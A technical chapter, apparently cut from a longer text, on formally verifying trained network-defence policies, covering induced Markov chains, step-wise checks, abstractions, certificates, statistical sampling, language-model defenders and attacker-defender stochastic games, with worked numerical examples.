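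The procedure requires the network to always respond to the same state in the same way, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seeds of the language models. The model must have a finite number of states and actions. The policy must also be memoryless, which is a restriction in security because a defender that cannot directly see the attacker benefits from remembering past alerts. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* suggests working around this by adding the relevant history to the state. For example, a model could record how many of the last five steps had an alert, but each such addition multiplies the number of states.

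### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement learning methods produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and then draws one. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed how to build the chain for such a policy. COOL-MC follows every action that has a probability above zero and weights the transitions accordingly:

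Tr(s, s′) = Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. The resulting chain includes both the policy's randomness and the environment's. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses the same construction for policies trained with quantum reinforcement learning.

Suppose the defender in the example restores a foothold with probability 0.9 and monitors it with probability 0.1. From foothold, the next state is:

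- clean with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- foothold with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- breached with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

The probability of a breach within ten steps rises from 0.080 to 0.116, and the policy now violates the bound of 0.1.

The original version of COOL-MC used a shortcut for stochastic policies and followed only the likeliest action in each state. In the example, the shortcut would give 0.080 and wrongly report that the bound holds. Gross and Spieker compared it with the full construction on policies for three simple games:

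| Query | Likeliest action only | All possible actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway: reaching the far side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: any collision | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gave a collision probability of zero when the true probability was one. In the other two games it gave the right answer much faster, but a user can't tell from the output whether an answer is right. An organisation could also deploy the policy so that it always takes its most likely action, in which case the shortcut describes the deployed policy correctly.

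If the possible actions are known but their probabilities are not, COOL-MC can compute the best and worst cases over the possible choices. For a defender that might either monitor or restore at a foothold, the probability of a breach within ten steps is between 0.080 and 0.564.

### High accuracy does not imply the property

Counting how often the network agrees with a policy known to be good would take less computation. Gross measured both this agreement and the verified probability in the November 2026 study in which language models wrote the weights of policy networks, and the two were often only weakly related.

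A person can write the weights by hand because small networks can represent rules exactly. The networks in the study use relu(z) = max(0, z). For a whole number x and a whole-number threshold t, the difference relu(x − t + 1) − relu(x − t) is 1 if x is at least t and 0 otherwise. If g and h are two such tests, relu(g + h − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A rule like "isolate the machine if it has at least three alerts and at least two failed logins" therefore takes five neurons and a large weight on the output for "isolate".

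The study used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, and three tasks: the slippery grid, a taxi that must finish two jobs without running out of fuel, and a simplified stock market. The largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each run had three stages:

1. The language model read the PRISM code, the PCTL property and a description of the task, and wrote all the weights. A program rejected weights of the wrong shape, such as a matrix with 33 rows instead of 32. The language model also listed some states with the action it intended for each, so that the program could catch other slips, such as a transposed matrix.
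2. Storm computed the optimal actions in every state where the outcome was still open. The language model saw where its network disagreed with them and edited the weights, for up to five rounds.
3. COOL-MC and Storm checked the property. If the network violated it, the language model received the computed probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and tried again.

There were 18 runs, three for each combination of task and language model. All 18 networks reached the optimal probability after the first stage, before the language models had seen any optimal actions or any result from Storm. The tasks are small, public benchmarks, and Gross notes that the language models may have seen them in training.

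Accuracy in this study is the share of states in which the network's preferred action is optimal. Two of the taxi networks were only 39% accurate but still completed both jobs with probability 1. Their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome, and a taxi following the policy may never enter many of those states.

The reverse happened in a separate set of six runs with a stricter requirement. The taxi had to complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. In the run mentioned in the previous section, the second stage raised accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting this requirement from 1 to 0. The third stage then restored it using feedback from the model checker. None of the other 23 runs needed such a repair, but without it the pipeline would have returned a network that failed the requirement.

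A policy with 98.4% accuracy may still choose the wrong action in up to about 110 states of that model. If one of those states lies on the route the taxi always takes, every run breaks the requirement. Accuracy weights every state equally, but the probability of a temporal property depends on which states the policy visits and what its actions there lead to.

An extended version of the host example also shows that a network can be highly accurate and still leave a breach likely. Suppose the model also recorded which employee was logged in while the host was clean, giving 998 clean states, one foothold state and one breached state. A network that chose correctly everywhere except at the foothold, where it monitored instead of restoring, would be 99.9% accurate, but the probability of a breach within ten steps would be 0.564 instead of 0.080.

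Gross also checked the networks written for two taxi jobs on a model with three jobs. Four of the six completed the third job with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. Checking the two-job property could not have shown this difference, because the property is decided as soon as the second job is done. The eviction formula likewise covers a defender's behaviour only up to the eviction.

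### How large the chains get

The three applied COOL-MC studies of 2026 show how much smaller the chain can be than the full MDP:

| Model | Full MDP | Induced chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 states, 50.9 million transitions | 27,856 states, 227,468 transitions |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 states, 20.4 million transitions | 5,209 states, 41,987 transitions |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 states, 112,821 transitions | 717 states, 35,045 transitions |

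The platelet policy reaches about 0.3% of the states in its model, but the sepsis policy reaches every state in its own, so only the number of transitions falls. How much a security model would shrink depends on how much of the attacker's behaviour the defender's actions rule out. None of these studies is about defending a network.

In all three cases, Storm could also analyse the full MDP and compute the best possible policy. For the platelets, the best policy runs out of stock within 200 steps with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the risk under the trained network is about 90 million times higher. The sepsis study gives three reasons to train a network anyway. First, a policy computed by Storm is a list of actions for numbered states and cannot be applied to a situation outside the list, while a network works from measurements and may generalize. Second, COOL-MC's explanation methods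 can show which of those measurements a trained network relies on. Third, computing the best policy is infeasible for larger models, while checking one given policy may still be possible.

In the 2022 paper by Gross and co-authors, the full MDP for a ten-by-ten grid with two moving obstacles had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB of RAM. The chain for a trained policy still had about a million states but only 29 million transitions, and Storm could check it. Building the chain took 52 minutes because COOL-MC had to query the network in every state, and the model checking took less than four minutes. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, the chain grew to 3 million states and the model checking failed.

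## When the model is too large to enumerate

A network of 13 hosts is small for most organisations. If each host can be clean, scanned, under the attacker's partial control or under the attacker's full control, the model has 4¹³ states, or about 67 million. If the attacker also remembers which hosts it has already tried to break into, that adds a yes-or-no fact for each host and raises the total to about 550 billion. Every further host multiplies the total by eight, so a computer eight times as fast can handle only one more host in the same time. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

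In the 2022 grid experiment, COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build a chain of about a million states. At that pace, 67 million states would take about two and a half days, and 550 billion would take more than 50 years. The chain may be much smaller than the full MDP, but nobody can know how much smaller until it is built. Other models have infinitely many states, for example when traffic volume can take any value in a range.

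A team that cannot enumerate the states must give something up. It can check single decisions without modeling the environment, replace the model with a coarser one, look for a certificate that makes enumeration unnecessary, or sample runs.

### Checking single decisions

In step-wise verification, the user specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and a tool determines whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. The difficulty of this check depends on the size of the neural network rather than the number of states in the environment.

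The following network is small enough to check by hand. It receives x, which measures how busy the users of a host are (from 0 to 1), and y, which compares the current alert level with the usual one (from −1 to 1). As before, relu replaces negative numbers with zero.

- h₁ = relu(x + y)
- h₂ = relu(x − y)
- z = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6

The defender isolates the host when z is positive. When alerts are at their lowest (y = −1), z is at most −0.4, so the defender does not isolate the host. It must isolate the host whenever alerts are at or above their usual level, however busy the users are. X therefore contains all inputs with x and y between 0 and 1, and the forbidden outputs are z ≤ 0.

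A satisfiability search treats this as a set of constraints and looks for an input that meets all of them, including z ≤ 0. Each relu either passes its input through or outputs zero, and in each combination of these cases the network is a simple linear formula. Here x + y is never negative, so h₁ = x + y. That leaves two cases:

- If x ≥ y, then z = (x + y) − (x − y) + 0.6 = 2y + 0.6.
- If x < y, then z = x + y + 0.6.

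In both cases z is at least 0.6, so the policy satisfies the requirement for every input. If there were a violation, the search would return an input that causes it. However, a network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. Good solvers skip most of them, but the worst case remains exponential.

Bound propagation is faster and less precise. It computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. Over X, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so z must lie between 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4 and 2 − 0 + 0.6 = 2.6. The lower bound is negative, so the tool can't confirm the requirement. But z can never be −0.4, because h₁ = 0 requires x = 0 and h₂ = 1 requires x = 1. The separate ranges don't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

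The usual remedy is to split the input range and bound each part separately. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so z is at least 0.1. For x between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so z is again at least 0.1. One split was enough for a proof here, but large networks can need exponentially many.

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues recommend satisfiability solvers for debugging, because they produce concrete examples of failure, and bound propagation for certifying whole regions of inputs. On their reinforcement learning benchmarks, which tested resistance to sensor noise, bound propagation consistently outperformed the exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

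The survey also compares tools that look for all the inputs on which a policy chooses a forbidden action. Developers can use such a map of failures to decide where to retrain the policy or override it. These are the results for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions:

| Method | Share of unsafe inputs found | Error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
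| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

The probabilistic methods are roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times faster than exact enumeration, but they miss almost a tenth of the unsafe inputs. This may be acceptable for choosing new training data, but it doesn't justify claiming that the policy is safe outside the regions found. The advantage also depends on the task. On Dubins rejoin, a harder task, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 79% of the unsafe inputs, and RF-ProVe took 66 seconds to find 90%. All these times are for analyzing a single decision of the policy, without modeling the environment or any later steps.

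Step-wise verification suits rules about one decision, such as "never isolate the payment server on a single weak alert", and questions about whether a little sensor noise can change an action. The check on the smart-grid defender was step-wise.

### Why checked decisions do not add up to a safe run

Suppose a step-wise check finds that a policy takes a bad action in 0.1% of situations. If a run has 500 steps and the situations are independent, the chance of at least one bad action is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per step would have to be at most about 0.002%.

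The steps of a real run are not independent, and the per-step figure does not account for whether the policy ever enters the situations it handles badly.

A proof that each decision is acceptable on its own does not guarantee that a sequence of decisions is acceptable. Suppose three mail servers share the load and a rule allows the defender to isolate any one of them when it looks infected. A policy that isolates a different server at each of three consecutive steps obeys the rule every time and still cuts off everyone's email. Step-wise checks can also raise false alarms, since an input that triggers a violation may never occur in operation.

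### Following the policy for several steps

One way to bring the environment back into the verification is to chain copies of the neural network together. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) does this with a tool called whiRL. To check k steps, whiRL makes k copies of the network, adds constraints that encode how each action affects the next input, and gives the result to a step-wise solver. For a network with n neurons, the worst case grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ.

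Eliyahu and colleagues tried whiRL on learned policies for controlling internet traffic, streaming video and scheduling jobs in a data centre. The traffic controller, Aurora, sets the rate at which a computer sends data. With only two copies of the network, whiRL found that Aurora could keep reducing its rate to the minimum and stay there even though the connection was excellent. Another requirement was that Aurora must not keep up its rate forever while it is losing many packets. whiRL found no violation within eight steps, but the time it needed rose quickly:

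| Steps checked | Time |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | Seconds |
| 4 to 6 | Minutes |
| 7 and 8 | Hours |
| 9 and 10 | No answer after 24 hours |

Aurora has 48 neurons, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers had to retrain it with ReLU activation functions because the solver could not handle the original ones. For a network defender that acts every five seconds, eight steps cover 40 seconds.

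When the environment's reactions are too complicated to describe exactly, a whiRL user can over-approximate them by allowing every next state that could occur and some that can't. The method stays sound because if no run in this larger set violates the property, no real run does either. However, a violation that the tool reports may include a step that can't really happen, so someone has to check it.

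In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extended this approach to policies with memory, to several agents at once, and to LTL formulas without a time limit. They first try bound propagation and, if it fails, use an exact optimization method. An example from their paper shows why the second stage is necessary. A network with three ReLU neurons takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and adds its previous output to the new one. The true output is always 0, but bound propagation gives an upper limit of 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The error from each step feeds into the next, so a bound that is tight enough for one decision can be useless for a long run.

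For requirements without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues look for two kinds of evidence:

- An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set meets a requirement, the requirement holds forever. For the defender that reinstalls the workstation at every step, the single state with the attacker outside is an invariant, and it proves G ¬breached.
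- A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached its goal. The run can repeat this loop forever, which refutes a formula such as F online. For a policy with memory, the memory has to return to its earlier value too.

The search may find neither, in which case the answer is "unknown". Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind.

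In tests, proving that one policy with two layers of 16 neurons would keep a pole balanced on a cart forever took between 5 and 12 seconds per proof. For a policy with a single layer of 32 neurons, some queries ran for hours and others exceeded the 10,000-second limit. Checking ten steps of a simulated moon landing took about 400 to 550 seconds, compared with 1,400 to 2,200 for the best earlier method. With two or four agents, the time still grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

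Both tools model what can happen in the environment, but not how likely it is. They can prove that an event never happens within the model, but not that its probability is at most 0.01. They are a good choice when a violation would show up within a few steps, or when an invariant is likely to exist.

### Grouping states into an abstraction

An abstraction is a smaller model in which each state stands for a group of original states. The policy may behave differently across the states in a group, so an interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A model checker then calculates with the worst values in those ranges.

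In the single-host example from the previous section, the defender has to restore a foothold before it becomes a breach. Suppose the full model also records many details about the foothold, and the policy always restores it except in a few unusual situations, which make up 5% of the decisions on a foothold. In those situations, it restores with probability 0.8 and otherwise monitors. The true probability of a breach within ten steps is then 0.084, which is below the limit of 0.1.

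An abstraction that merges all the footholds into one state only records that the probability of a restore is between 0.8 and 1. The model checker has to assume 0.8 every time and reports a breach probability of at most 0.153. This bound is correct, but it can't show that the policy meets the limit. If the abstraction keeps the unusual footholds in a separate group and records how often they occur, the reported bound returns to 0.084.

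In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker automated this procedure for neural networks that choose actions probabilistically. Their program starts with large regions of a continuous state space and uses exact optimization to bound the probability of each action within a region. It splits the region if the bounds are too far apart. They prove that the maximum failure probability in the resulting interval MDP is never below the true one.

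The bound depends heavily on how the program draws the regions. One test was a car that has to avoid hitting the car in front for seven steps. These are four of the twelve results for the same policy:

| Shape of regions | Widest range allowed | Merges overlapping regions | States | Bound on crash probability | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
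| Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |

All four bounds are correct, so the true probability of a crash is at most 0.031. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the policy crashes more often than not. Similarly, for a policy that bounces a ball, the bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangles and 0 with octagons. A high bound from an abstraction is therefore no evidence of a bad policy until someone has tried a finer abstraction.

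The finer abstractions soon become too large as well. With three hours per test and only a few state variables, Bacci and Parker could typically check periods of at most 6 to 20 steps. Their earlier method, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, covers policies that choose a fixed action which the equipment sometimes fails to carry out. Network defenders face a similar problem when a restore command fails.

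Abstraction is the natural choice when the requirement includes a probability and many states differ only in ways that hardly matter. A model of 13 hosts might group identical workstations and record only how many are in each condition. If ten of the hosts are interchangeable and each has four possible conditions, this reduces about a million combinations (4¹⁰) to 286. The grouping is exact only if the policy also treats those hosts alike, and a trained network may respond differently to an alert on workstation 3 than to the same alert on workstation 7.

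### Certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and changes in a prescribed way as the system runs. If such a function exists, the property holds, and nobody has to check individual runs. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) presents certificates as a way to avoid the large finite models that abstraction produces.

For a requirement such as "evict the attacker before a breach with probability at least 0.99", the function V has to meet three conditions:

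1. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
2. V is at least 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in every breached state.
3. In every other state, until the attacker has been evicted, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount. States where V is already 100 or more are exempt.

V must also never be negative. It is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value. If V starts at 1, it can reach 100 in at most 1% of runs, because otherwise its average would rise above 1. And since V has to keep falling by a fixed amount on average, a run can't continue forever without an eviction or a breach.

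In the first example, the attacker is on the workstation. A restore evicts the attacker with probability 0.995 and lets the attacker reach the server with probability 0.005. Let V be 1 on the workstation, 100 on the server and 0.1 outside. After a restore, the expected value of V is 0.995 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 100, or about 0.6. This is lower than 1, which proves the requirement. The proof required checking one step from one state, and in a large model it would still require checking only one step from each state.

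Finding V takes more work when there are infinitely many states. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a second neural network to serve as V. A verifier checks the conditions on a grid of points and covers the space between them by using a limit on how fast V can change. When a condition fails, the verifier either refines the grid or returns the failing points for more training.

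High probabilities make this harder. For a probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones, and such a steep function needs a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only rises from 0 to about 14. They also compute tighter limits on how fast the network's output can change.

With both improvements, the method proved success probabilities of 99.9999% on four benchmarks with two state variables, in about three minutes or less on average. On two benchmarks with three variables, it reached 99.9999% and 99.99% within ten minutes. With four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

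The training also adjusts the policy to make a proof easier, so the guarantee covers the adjusted policy, not the original network. If the search fails, we still don't know whether the policy satisfies the property, since a better search might have found a certificate.

Certificates can also prove properties other than eviction before a breach. Abate lists supermartingale rules for requirements that something happens eventually, keeps happening forever or never happens, and for a wide class of temporal formulas that combine these. Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates shift the difficulty to verifying the network that represents the certificate.

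In security, this approach best suits physical systems such as power grids, where voltages and frequencies change smoothly and a few variables may describe the part that matters. It suits computer networks less well. A host is either clean or breached, so a limit on how fast V changes is little help in checking the states between grid points. Even a network of 13 hosts also has far more variables than the benchmarks had.

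### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking, an alternative to exact computation, is often the only option for large models. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that it can handle models with billions of states. It also works with any policy that can run in a simulator, whatever its architecture.

Suppose a team simulates 3,000 independent runs and the defender fails in none of them. If the true failure probability were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1%. If one run had failed, the team would need about 4,700 runs to make the same claim. To support the eviction threshold of 0.9999 with the same confidence, it would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

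The 95% describes the procedure rather than the policy, and means that a team using the procedure many times will get a correct bound at least 95% of the time. This no longer holds if the team tests many policies and reports only the best result. If it tests 20 policies that each fail slightly more than 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. D'Argenio and colleagues face the same problem when comparing many strategies, and solve it by requiring higher confidence for each test.

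The bound also applies only to the mix of situations that the simulator generates. Suppose one simulated attack in 2,000 uses a technique that always defeats the defender. The chance that 3,000 runs never include it is 22%. The claim of at most 0.1% is still correct, because the technique causes a failure in only 0.05% of runs. But if real attackers adopt the technique, the defender will fail every time they use it.

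Sampling gives an even weaker guarantee when the attacker can choose its actions. A simulator has to pick a strategy for the attacker, and D'Argenio and colleagues report that many tools choose at random among the available actions. Their own method tries many strategies, each encoded as a single number. It can find a strategy that achieves a certain result, but it can't rule out a better one among those it never tried. They describe this as a fundamental limit of sampling without further knowledge of the model.

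A team should therefore sample when the other methods can't handle the model and the team needs only an average over known conditions. It can also sample before attempting a proof, since a failure in the first hundred runs makes the proof unnecessary.

### Memory, teams and long runs

Marzari and colleagues name several problems that current methods do not solve. Many policies with memory are recurrent networks, which choose each action based on the current alerts and a set of internal values carried over from the previous step. A verifier should consider only the internal values that some real history could produce, but there is no practical way to describe that set exactly. If the verifier includes other values, it may report failures that could never happen.

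The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Checking each agent separately avoids this, but according to the survey, it is an open question when separate checks are enough. For example, two defenders might each have permission to reboot one of a pair of backup servers. Each would pass its own check, but the service would go down if both rebooted at once.

Long runs remain difficult for every method that proves properties over time. Serious failures are often rare events that build up slowly, and worst-case methods either miss them because they stop too early or exaggerate them because their errors accumulate. The survey also found no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps, and whiRL, interval MDPs and certificates were all tested on different tasks, so their reported times are hard to compare.

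### Language models as policies

An organisation might also use a large language model as its defender, with a program that turns alerts into text and the model's reply into an action. Language models are built on the transformer, an architecture that processes a whole sequence of text at once and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each part should influence the others.

Attention does not break down into a manageable number of linear cases as ReLU does, and Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem. The tools they compare support transformers only for checking whether a single decision is robust, and Marzari and colleagues do not rate that support as ready for use on trained policies. Size is another obstacle. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit of the best verifiers at tens of thousands of neurons. Tools have improved, but language models have billions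 of weights.

The inputs are also hard to specify. For a small network, "alert level between 0 and 1" defines a set that a tool can split and bound. A language model reads log entries, file names and emails, some of which the attacker may have written, and no simple range of numbers corresponds to "any log entry an attacker could produce".

Exact model checking avoids these problems but has to query the language model in every state. One language model in the previous section took more than four hours for 17 states, and at that pace 67 million states would take about 1,800 years. Faster hardware and parallel queries would help, but only for small models of the environment.

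Exact checking also requires a memoryless policy, but a language model agent usually keeps a record of what it has seen and done, and the whole record influences its next action. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible records after 20 steps, and each counts as a different state.

Sampling still works, because it treats the language model as a black box. An hour of defence at five seconds per step requires 720 decisions, so 3,000 runs require about 2.2 million. If each reply takes one second, the runs take 25 days on one machine, or about six hours on 100. Sampling gives the same kind of statistical bound as for any other policy, and the bound is valid only for the attacks and text that the simulator produces.

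Another option is to verify something smaller. In a November 2026 study by Gross, for example, language models wrote the weights of small policy networks. The guarantee then covers the small network, which can run without the language model. A team can also put a shield between the language model and the real computer network to block forbidden actions, whatever the model replies. For rules about single actions, such as "never switch off the payment server", the team then has to verify only the shield. Rules about what happens over time are harder to enforce this way because the shield needs a model of the environment to work out which actions lead to a violation later. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated such shields mainly in small, discrete environments.

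## Including an attacker who reacts and deceives

In the single-host example, the attacker gains a foothold with probability 0.1 per step, whatever the defender does. A fixed probability is often enough for ordinary safety, where the danger comes from wear, weather or mistakes, but an attacker chooses when to act. Suppose a sensor detects nothing in one step out of a thousand. A random disk failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in that step, whereas an attacker who can tell when the sensor is down waits for that step to act.

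A security result therefore needs a threat model, an explicit list of what the attacker can see, change and do. In M, the attacker can follow a fixed script, choose freely among listed actions, or play a game in which the defender also chooses.

These options lead to very different numbers even for one host. To compare them, we now let an attacker with a foothold hide it, for example by deleting the log entries that would raise an alert. The policy then observes a clean host, so it monitors instead of restoring. Its weights haven't changed, but the chance of a breach in that step rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

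### Scripted and trained attackers

A script fixes the attacker's behaviour in every state, possibly with some randomness. With the policy fixed too, the model checker computes a single probability. If the script never hides the foothold, the probability of a breach within ten steps is 0.080, as before. If it hides the foothold at random in half of all steps, the probability is 0.281. Each figure is exact for its own script but doesn't apply to any other attacker. Similarly, a score against the scripted attacker of a benchmark such as CAGE 4 applies only to that attacker.

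Training an attacker usually produces a more dangerous script than writing one by hand. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) had an agent cross a six-by-six grid while an adversary tried to collide with it. One adversary patrolled three fixed cells near the goal, one patrolled five, and another learned by trial and error how to cause collisions. Tests against the patrols alone would have made the agent look nearly safe. When it could see the cells around it, it collided with the five-cell patrol in 0% of episodes and the three-cell patrol in 7%, but with the learning adversary in 41%.

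The researchers then tried three defences against the learning adversary and used PRISM to compute the probability that the agent reaches its goal within 100 steps:

| Defence | Collision rate | Reaches the goal within 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 0 |
| Extra reward for getting closer to the goal | 5% | 0.1 |
| Extra reward for places with few collisions | 30% | 0 |
| Take the second-best move if the best one leads into the adversary | 0% | 0 |

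The last defence prevented collisions but kept the agent away from its goal. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues judged none of the four cases safe.

The Markov chain has only 36 states, one for each position of the agent. It omits the adversary's position and reflects the adversary's influence only through what the agent had learned after 2,000 episodes. The probabilities therefore depend on that adversary at that point in its training. Testing against a trained attacker can give a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

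### Every attacker the model allows

To find the highest probability of a breach that any attacker can achieve, the modeller leaves the attacker's choices open while the policy still fixes the defender's. The result is again an MDP, but now the attacker makes the decisions. The model checker solves it using the same Bellman equations as before.

In the host example, the attacker has one decision to make at each step with a foothold. Showing the foothold leads to a breach within k steps with probability 0.1 + 0.9c(k−1), where c again stands for the clean state. Hiding it leads to a breach with probability 0.5 + 0.5f(k−1). The second number is always at least as large, so the best attack is to hide every time, and the equations become

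f(k) = 0.5 + 0.5 f(k−1)

c(k) = 0.9 c(k−1) + 0.1 f(k−1)

The solution for the foothold is f(k) = 1 − 0.5ᵏ. Starting from a clean host, the probability of a breach within ten steps is 0.564, about seven times the original 0.080. The policy therefore violates the bound of 0.1 that it satisfied against the attacker who never hides.

The figure of 0.564 covers every attacker who uses the listed actions, including those who remember earlier steps or act at random. The model checker can also return the strategy that achieves the maximum, which gives the developer a concrete attack to defend against.

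### A game between attacker and defender

A stochastic game leaves both sides' choices open. It can determine whether any defender at all could meet the requirement, which is worth knowing before anyone retrains a policy. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, introduced a logic for such games called rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards, and extended PRISM to check it. rPATL adds to PCTL an operator that names the players who work together:

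⟨⟨defender⟩⟩ P≤0.1 (F≤20 breached)

The formula is true if the defender has a strategy that keeps the probability of a breach within 20 steps at or below 0.1, whatever strategy the attacker uses. The limit is 20 steps because each of the ten rounds now has two moves, one by the attacker and one by the defender.

In a turn-based game, each state belongs to the player who moves next. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, describe the calculation. For the probability xₖ(s) of a breach within k steps, it differs from the one for an MDP only in the rule for states that are not yet breached:

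- xₖ(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′) if the defender moves in s
- xₖ(s) = the maximum over actions a of the same sum if the attacker moves in s

For the host, the value is 0.080, so the formula is true. A defender can achieve this without seeing the foothold by restoring the host at every step, but this makes the machine unusable. Under the trained policy, the value is still 0.564. A true ⟨⟨defender⟩⟩ formula proves that a good enough defender exists. To check whether its own policy is good enough, a team has to fix that policy and let only the attacker choose.

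| Model of the attacker | Breach within ten rounds | What the number proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Script that never hides | 0.080 | The risk from that script |
| Script that hides half the time | 0.281 | The risk from that script |
| Free choice against the trained policy | 0.564 | The highest risk from any attacker with these actions |
| Game in which both sides choose | 0.080 | The lowest such risk that any defender can guarantee |

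If the defender cannot guarantee the bound in a turn-based game, the attacker has a strategy that breaks it whatever the defender does. Better training cannot fix this, so the organisation has to change the computer network or the requirement.

The result also depends on whether the players see each other's choices. Suppose an attacker strikes one of two servers and the defender can guard only one. A player who sees the other's choice before moving can always win. If neither sees the other's choice, a defender who picks a server by coin toss loses half the time, and no strategy can guarantee better. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) covers this last kind of game, in which players move at the same time. These games take more work to solve, because a single minimum or maximum per state is no longer enough. Policies that always give the same action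 for the same observation are also vulnerable in these games, because an attacker who knows the policy can predict which server it will guard.

*Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios* translates attack-defence trees, which diagram an attacker's possible steps and the defender's countermeasures, into two-player stochastic games. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) argues that most research on security games lets both sides see all of the opponent's moves, although real defenders miss many of them. A strategy from such a game may be impossible to carry out because it reacts to things the defender cannot see. Restricting what a player sees makes the game much harder to solve, and in the worst case no algorithm can find the best strategy.

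### What the worst case costs and what it leaves out

The state must include everything the attacker can know or remember, so a model with a capable attacker grows quickly. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), the standard tool, PRISM-games, constructs the whole game before it verifies anything. Kwiatkowska and colleagues stored games in a compressed form, which made building them much faster and sometimes sped up the calculation. Even so, Pranger and Könighofer say in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that their own tool is restricted to small state spaces. Before that paper, their tool also had no sound method for games.

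The worst case can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Pranger and Könighofer explain that a modeller can get worst-case guarantees by replacing probabilities with an adversary's choices. If someone did this for every probability in the host example, the attacker could choose to gain a foothold in the first step and make the restore fail in the second, so a breach within two steps would be certain for every possible defender. The modeller therefore has to decide which uncertainties the attacker controls, such as whether a log entry is deleted, and which are left to chance, such as whether a restore fails because of a faulty disk.

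An attacker can always try some abilities, but they don't always work. If an attempt to hide the foothold succeeds only one time in ten, the worst-case probability of a breach within ten steps is 0.116 instead of 0.564. Such a success rate needs evidence, because it may be based on attackers who were not trying very hard, and it can change when someone publishes a better tool.

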